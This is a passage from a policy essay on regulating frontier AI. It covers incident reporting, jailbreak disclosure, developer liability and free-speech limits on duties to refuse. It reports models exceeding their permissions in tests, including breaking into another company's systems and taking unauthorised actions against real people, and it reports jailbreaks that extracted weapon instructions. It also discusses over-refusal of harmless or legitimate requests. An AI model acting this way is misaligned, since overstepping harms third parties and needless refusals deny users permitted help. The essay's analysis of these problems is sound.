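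But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and some incidents in the summer of 2026 are hard to classify. Nolan relays a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a test and broke into another company's systems. Irregular, the security company that had set up the test incorrectly, stressed that the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Meta could argue that it never lost control of the model because the contractor had made a mistake, though the other company's systems were broken into either way.

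Counting incidents is also difficult. The UK AI Security Institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The institute attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours and didn't consider them 19 separate incidents. A law that fines developers for each missed report has to specify whether connected actions count as one incident or several.

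Amazon's discovery in June would probably not have been reportable under any of these definitions, because nobody had used the bypass to cause harm. Legislators could require reports of all jailbreaks, but if ten developers each learned of 20 a week, officials would receive more than 10,000 reports a year. Ziosi and colleagues list how incident reports are sorted among the choices that will affect how well California's law works. One solution is to require quick reports only for jailbreaks above a certain severity.

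Developers could report less serious cases through a system like the one American aviation has used since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Developers would likewise be more willing to report near misses if the reports weren't used as evidence against them.

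### Protecting people who find bypasses

Outside researchers uncover many jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains why they may hesitate to tell the developer. Trying to obtain forbidden answers breaks the usage policy, so researchers may lose their accounts. Companies' promises not to take action against people who report security flaws often exclude jailbreaks.

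OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is unclear whether they may warn a rival whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division exclude jailbreaks from their formal reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceX's AI division a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

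Developers do need some secrecy, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it, but temporary silence would be enough. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but they aren't paid.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account, and it may not cover someone who only asks a model dangerous questions. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour (no lawsuits) and a technical one (no account suspensions). A law could require developers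 to make those promises to researchers who report promptly, harm nobody and keep the method private until the developer has had time to fix the flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the government, and publish how long the fixes took. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that academic researchers released in July 2026, already sends the center reports of AI flaws, but developers can ignore them. A regulator that received the same reports could penalise a developer for missing a deadline.

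### Suing the developer

Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. If a stranger uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital or its patients might bring three kinds of claim against the developer.

| Claim | What the victim must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the harm | The attacker's crime comes between the developer and the victim |
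| Product liability for a defective design | A safer design was practical and would have prevented the harm | The court must treat the model as a product |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm, however careful the developer was | Courts usually apply this to whoever carries out the activity, not to the supplier |

In a negligence case, the attacker's crime doesn't automatically excuse the developer. In 1970, an American appeals court held a landlord responsible when an intruder assaulted a tenant in the hallway, because the landlord knew about earlier crimes and had let security decline. A developer that ignored a reported jailbreak is in a similar position. But many American courts don't let a stranger recover purely financial losses for negligence, so the hospital might get nothing for two days of cancelled appointments, even though a patient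 injured in the attack could sue.

Product liability focuses on the model's design rather than the developer's conduct. A victim might point to a competitor's classifier that would have stopped the same request at a reasonable cost. In the EU, a revised directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 expressly treats software as a product. Under the directive, the manufacturer's liability stays the same even if a third party contributed to the damage, as is usual when someone misuses a model. However, the directive compensates only individuals, so a hospital couldn't claim under it.

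Under strict liability, a court would not have to judge a developer's safeguards. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even if it took every precaution, and supporters would apply the same rule to the most dangerous models. Developers would then have a reason to reduce risks that no regulator had noticed. But the rule generally doesn't make the dynamite's manufacturer pay, and a developer whose customer attacks someone is more like the manufacturer than the blasting company. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns, so the law would need to require insurance.

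All three claims require proof of causation. Suppose certain attackers succeed 20% of the time with ordinary tools and 50% of the time with a model. Of every 50 successes with the model, about 20 would have happened anyway, so the model made the difference in 30, or 60%. That would satisfy a civil court, which requires causation to be more likely than not. If the model raised the success rate only to 35%, it would have made the difference in 15 of 35 successes, or 43%. Every victim who relied on these figures alone would then lose, even though the model had caused many of the successful attacks.

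So the model has to more than double the attackers' success rate. Some American courts have used this threshold in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. A particular case may have better evidence, such as a conversation in which the model corrected the mistake that was holding the attacker back. But the victim may not know that the attacker used a model, the developer may have deleted the conversation, and the developer has no record if the attacker ran an open-weight model. The EU's revised directive lets courts presume causation in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

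Courts have decided little so far. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before he killed himself. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The case also concerned harm to the user rather than to a stranger. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is only weeks old. No American court seems to have issued a final judgment yet that makes a developer pay for an attack by one of its users.

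### Should compliance protect a developer in court?

A legislature could offer developers a *safe harbour*, which protects them from some lawsuits if they meet a set standard. This would give them a clear target and a strong reason to reach it, and it would keep juries in those cases from judging their precautions with hindsight.

It could also make companies more willing to listen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks may later help a victim prove negligence. A developer may therefore prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report. Under American evidence law, a victim generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company had been careless, but this rule doesn't cover a report that arrived before the accident.

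The case against a safe harbour is that it gives developers less reason to exceed the standard, even when they know it is out of date. Victims would also bear losses that the developer could have prevented. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a state bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI retreated after public criticism.

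A safe harbour from liability would reward companies for promising little if they only had to follow their own frameworks. It is easier to defend if an outside body sets the standard and a developer loses protection if it learns of a serious flaw and fails to act. A legislature could also treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care and let the victim rebut it.

### Too few experts, too few companies

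Every means of enforcement except private lawsuits needs officials who understand frontier models, and there are few of them. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Since their report, one contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

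Licensed verifiers would ease the shortage, because developers would pay for most of the technical work. Officials would still have to judge the verifiers' methods, and the FRONTIER Act gives them 180 days to write the licensing rules. The bill lets the Commerce Department charge developers fees, but only enough to run a register of large developers. A broader fee could pay for investigators too.

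Critics also worry that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Nolan's source said officials had discussed the unpublished framework with only a handful of companies. Smaller and open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

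The best reply is to write the rules in public. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to publish its draft rules and invite comments, while the executive order has no such requirement. The bill's audits also wouldn't burden many small firms, because a company at the $50 million revenue threshold would need an audit only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. An audit that cost $5 million would be a tenth of that company's revenue but only 0.5% of its AI spending.

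The states might lose much of their own power, however. The July text would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Those requirements are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would affect existing laws. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the computation threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the federal law could cover fewer capable models, and the states couldn't add requirements in these areas for the models it missed.

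Supporters can reply that developers release the same model everywhere and shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different sets of rules. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties in court, and general laws such as the one California is using against OpenAI would remain in force. But the bill sets no separate starting date for the override, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. During that year, states might be unable to enforce their rules, and the main federal rules wouldn't yet apply. Congress could prevent this by delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

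## Would such rules restrict free speech or legitimate research?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to abridge the freedom of speech. It restrains only governments, so a developer may refuse any request without violating it. Someone could challenge a law that requires refusals, but they would have to establish that a model's output is speech, that the speech belongs to a person or company with rights, and that the law restricts its content rather than conduct.

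The government could lose on all three points and still save the law by justifying it. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to most laws that single out speech for its content, so the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary. If a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires only an important reason and a reasonable fit between the law and that reason.

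### Is a model's output speech?

The best-known ruling left open whether chatbot output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the company compared its chatbots to video game characters, which courts protect as speech (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report republished by the Free Speech Center. The parties settled in January 2026, before the court resolved the question.

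In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, a law professor argues that stringing words together is the definition of speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* presents the opposite view, that a language model predicts likely words without intending to communicate anything. A writer at the think tank AEI replies that American law has never required a human to produce the expression at the moment of utterance, only that the expression be communicative. A Georgia state court has leaned toward the AEI writer's view, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

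AEI's view will probably prevail for written answers, because a reader can learn the same thing from a paragraph whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that courts will probably protect model outputs, and it advises policymakers to plan for strong protection.

### Whose speech would it be?

No one has to give the chatbot itself any rights. The lawyers in *Garcia* argued over a 1983 case in which the owners of a talking cat named Blackie objected to paying for a business licence. According to the National Constitution Center, the court joked that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself". Garcia's lawyers cited the case to argue that the company's claim fails without a human speaker.

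AI output might count as the developer's speech. In *AI + 1A* (2026), Barthold argues that choosing training data and shaping guardrails are forms of editorial control, which the Supreme Court protected for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice*. But Larry Lessig, a legal scholar cited in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), argues that words aren't a programmer's speech if no individual programmed their substance in advance.

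The editorial theory fits dangerous instructions poorly. When a jailbreak extracts a recipe for a weapon, the developer has usually trained the model to refuse, so it can hardly claim the recipe as its own message. A developer that deliberately built a model to answer everything would have a better claim.

Users may also have a free speech claim, as the recipients of an AI system's output. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, and AEI cites decisions that protected drug-price advertisements and communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert this right on behalf of its users. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the company could therefore invoke a right to receive speech even though the court was not yet willing to call the output speech.

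A legal challenge based on users' rights is the most likely to succeed, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. The digital-rights group EFF warns that if chatbot outputs had no free-speech protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. China's standard, which tests whether models refuse questions that conflict with "socialist core values", suggests that this fear is plausible.

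### Code that people can read and machines can run

Some of the most dangerous answers are computer code, which both expresses ideas and makes machines do things. American courts first faced this problem when the government required licences to export encryption software, including by posting it online. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) reviews the cases.

In *Bernstein* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption algorithm. Two of three appeals judges held that its source code, the version that people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. They struck down the export licence requirement, but the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger* (2000), the judges went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general.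 They called for intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules could stand.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech between programmers, but upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted what the code did. It also held that commands addressed only to a computer are never protected. When an AI agent breaks into a network, most of its output is such commands, so a legislature can forbid the break-in much more easily than it can forbid an explanation of how to do it.

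In February 2026, Krause wrote a federal appeals court's opinion in a case about files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to residents who didn't have a manufacturer's licence. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims its protection must show how people use the code to communicate. The company that distributed the files hadn't explained this, so it lost. Krause added that laws against spreading computer viruses or ransomware aren't automatically unconstitutional.

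Under this test, a bare exploit gets less protection than the same exploit in a tutorial. Humans can't read model weights, which suggests that the First Amendment might not apply at all to limits on publishing them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which resembles the professor's reason for publishing in *Bernstein*.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. The Court asks for a response before deciding whether to hear a case, so it may still decline this one.

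### The bomb article and the murder manual

Courts have also considered dangerous instructions in plain English. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the reporter Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge still blocked publication, partly because wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article.

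The ruling gives some support for restricting an answer that combines scattered public facts. But no higher court reviewed it, and it rested on a statute about nuclear secrets. The case also shows that a ban achieves little once someone else has published the information.

In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court let the relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, for aiding the murders. The killer had followed many of the book's instructions. The court distinguished detailed instructions for a crime from abstract advocacy, which is protected unless it is likely to incite lawbreaking at once. The case was unusually easy because the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. The publisher settled before trial.

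Congress took a similar approach in 1999 with 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that the lesson be used for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to teach this to a particular person while knowing that they plan such a crime. The law does not apply to a chemistry teacher who has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

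Nearly every AI developer falls outside both *Rice* and section 842(p), since it neither wants its model to help a bomber nor knows what each user plans. A law that punished developers for carelessness, or for any dangerous answer, would go well beyond both. Courts might still uphold it, since preventing mass deaths is as compelling a reason as a government can have, but neither *Rice* nor section 842(p) settles whether they would.

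In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny and still upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert advice, even advice on resolving disputes peacefully. However, the ban covered only people who knowingly worked with such a group, and left everyone free to speak independently.

### A manual that answers back

Supporters of a duty to withhold can argue that AI models pose a greater danger than any of the publishing cases suggests. *Hit Man* gave every reader the same text, whereas a model can answer each user's questions and adapt its advice to his equipment. Failed experiments used to stop many people who owned the right book, but a model can tell a user why his last attempt failed. It can do this for thousands of people at once, at any hour, without becoming suspicious as a human expert would.

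Dangerous information from a chatbot can also harm people other than the user. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly to protect the free exchange of ideas. Those readers had at least chosen to trust the book. An epidemic started with a chatbot's help could harm millions of people who made no such choice.

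*Winter* itself supports this argument, because the court distinguished the mushroom book from an aeronautical chart, which it compared to a compass. Pilots rely on a chart's data without debating its ideas, and courts had treated charts as products. Step-by-step correction of a laboratory procedure seems closer to a chart than to that book.

But an answer doesn't lose protection just because it is tailored to one person. Colorado had banned talk therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and *The First Amendment in Therapy* reports that two lower courts treated the therapy as professional conduct. In March 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* and sent the case back for strict scrutiny, according to SCOTUSblog. The majority wrote that "The First Amendment is no word game," as quoted by CAFE. A legislature therefore can't escape scrutiny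 just by calling a model's answers "assistance".

Colorado's conversion therapy law let counsellors express one view and forbade the other. A ban on weapons instructions would not have this defect, because instructions for growing a virus don't express a view in a debate. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports that two justices in the majority wrote separately that a law neutral between viewpoints might be a harder case.

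A pending suit may test where tailored help stops being protected. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused man plan the attack. According to PBS News, her complaint describes him asking when the student union was busiest. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the chatbot seems to have given neutral answers to questions that didn't obviously reveal a murderous purpose.

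OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known the FSU shooter's plans (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow answers that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida has also sued, accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). That is the theory from *Rice*, but the publisher there conceded its intent, and OpenAI has not.

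A question about opening hours is harmless on its own, so whether answering it is harmful depends on what the user revealed in the rest of the conversation. The argument that a model differs from a book is very strong when a user has announced a harmful plan and the model keeps helping. It is weakest for hacking, where strangers often have legitimate reasons to ask for the same tailored help.

### A forbidden answer or a safety process?

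The constitutional risk depends heavily on how a legislature writes the duty.

| Duty | Main objection | Government's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the answers on a list | The law targets content | The list is short, and the danger is mass death |
| Test for severe risks and follow a safety plan | Officials may use the plan to demand refusals | The law governs the company's work and names no answer |
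| Publish the plan | The law forces a company to speak | Customers need facts about a product's safety |
| Get approval before release | The law blocks speech in advance | Some releases can't be undone |

A ban on AI systems giving listed answers would probably face strict scrutiny. It would be most likely to survive if it covered only answers about a few weapons of mass destruction and exempted public information. It would also need to excuse developers' honest failures. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know its contents. Under that rule, booksellers would have sold only books they had inspected, and the public would have lost access to lawful books as well. A developer fined for every dangerous answer would likewise have reason to refuse lawful questions.

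The rules must also be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. Krause rejected a vagueness challenge to New Jersey's law because it covered a narrow class of files, those that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, and whether a file can do that is a question of fact. A law against sharing "hacking instructions" would be much harder to defend against the same challenge.

A duty to run a safety process avoids most free speech problems, because a developer can violate it even if its model produces no output, for example by skipping a test. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* finds clear precedent for software rules that don't depend on content. But if officials rejected every plan that let a model discuss a certain subject, a court could treat the process as a content ban.

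Requiring companies to publish information poses a different risk to free speech. In 2024, an appeals court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. SB 53 requires more factual information, such as how a company tests its model. A company might still object to giving its opinion of how likely a catastrophe is.

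Requiring approval before release raises the concern of *prior restraint*, which stops speech before anyone has heard it. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption licences partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to reach a court. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also required a licence and set no criteria for granting one. If courts treat access to a model as access to speech, any power to block a release will need clear criteria and fast judicial review. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would come with written reasons and time limits, but most legal challenges would have to wait for a final order.

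### How Europe would test the same rule

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information", but lets governments limit it by law for purposes such as national security and preventing crime. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business, works similarly. European judges ask whether a limit serves a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, goes no further than necessary and imposes a burden in proportion to the benefit. They don't have to decide first whether the rule targets content or conduct.

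A narrow ban on weapons instructions is easier to defend in Europe than in the United States. The EU already requires websites to remove terrorist content, including instructions for making explosives, within an hour of an official order, but it exempts material published for education, journalism or research. A rule that denied information to virologists and anonymous strangers alike would be hard to justify as necessary if checking the virologists' identities were practical.

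Courts don't always settle whether a government can restrict the publication of research. In 2012, the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before he published experiments on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He got one, but his institution challenged the requirement. A court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court set that judgment aside two years later without deciding whether the government could require the licence.

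### Who gets refused?

A rule can be constitutional and still obstruct useful work. AI models refuse some requests by mistake. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and found that one version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused more than a third. Better training has since removed most of these errors, but it doesn't help professionals whose requests developers deliberately block because an attacker could send the same ones.

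In security, the evidence is mostly individual accounts. Rob T. Lee described diverted investigations, and Hugging Face said it resorted to a Chinese model during the July intrusion. Both have a professional interest in fewer restrictions, since Lee trains security staff and Hugging Face promotes open models, but their complaints match Anthropic's admission that its cyber safeguards block legitimate work.

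For biology, the best evidence is indirect. Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks two months after releasing the model, so the company itself came to judge that their benefits hadn't justified their drawbacks.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm safeguards do by delaying security repairs or leading scientists to abandon experiments. A developer could measure the effect on repairs by giving two groups of defenders the same tasks, one with ordinary safeguards and one without, and counting how many flaws each group fixes. Legislators who require a test of how much a model helps attackers could require this one too.

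Older restrictions on research give some idea of how large the burden could be. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on who may work with dangerous pathogens. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. New funding helped increase the number of papers, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much public money as before. The rules may not explain all of the higher cost, since a field that expands quickly can also become less efficient.

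### Who gets let in?

Verified access is meant to spare legitimate users these burdens, and it largely works for those who get it. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue setting, for example, GPT-6 Astra writes most of the proof-of-concept code that it otherwise withholds.

The early programmes favoured large, well-connected institutions. Technology giants were among the founding partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program has no security department to apply for access, though a flaw in the program may endanger all of those companies. OpenAI's acceptance of individuals who verify their identity is an improvement, but an identity document doesn't show that the volunteer maintains the program.

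Such rules may favor large institutions less than critics fear. Dias and colleagues had expected pathogen research to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, but it didn't. However, pathogen researchers already worked in laboratories, whereas much security work happens outside any institution.

Security researchers without an employer to vouch for them could instead prove that they control the server they want to test. Companies that issue certificates for secure websites routinely check this by asking the applicant to place a particular file on the site, which costs almost nothing. A developer could use the same check before its model tests a server. The check would cover attacks that the developer's own agent carries out on that server, but it would not make exploit code safe to hand over, since the same code may work on every other server with the same flaw. Biologists have no comparable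 check, so they would still need a university or professional body to vouch for them.

A law that made verification compulsory would again raise First Amendment questions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the propaganda case that AEI cites, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign political mail until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court reasoned that people would hesitate to tell the government what they wanted to read. Exploit code is more dangerous than a pamphlet, so a court would probably accept more checking for it. A register kept by developers or universities, with a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, would still be easier to defend than one kept by the government.
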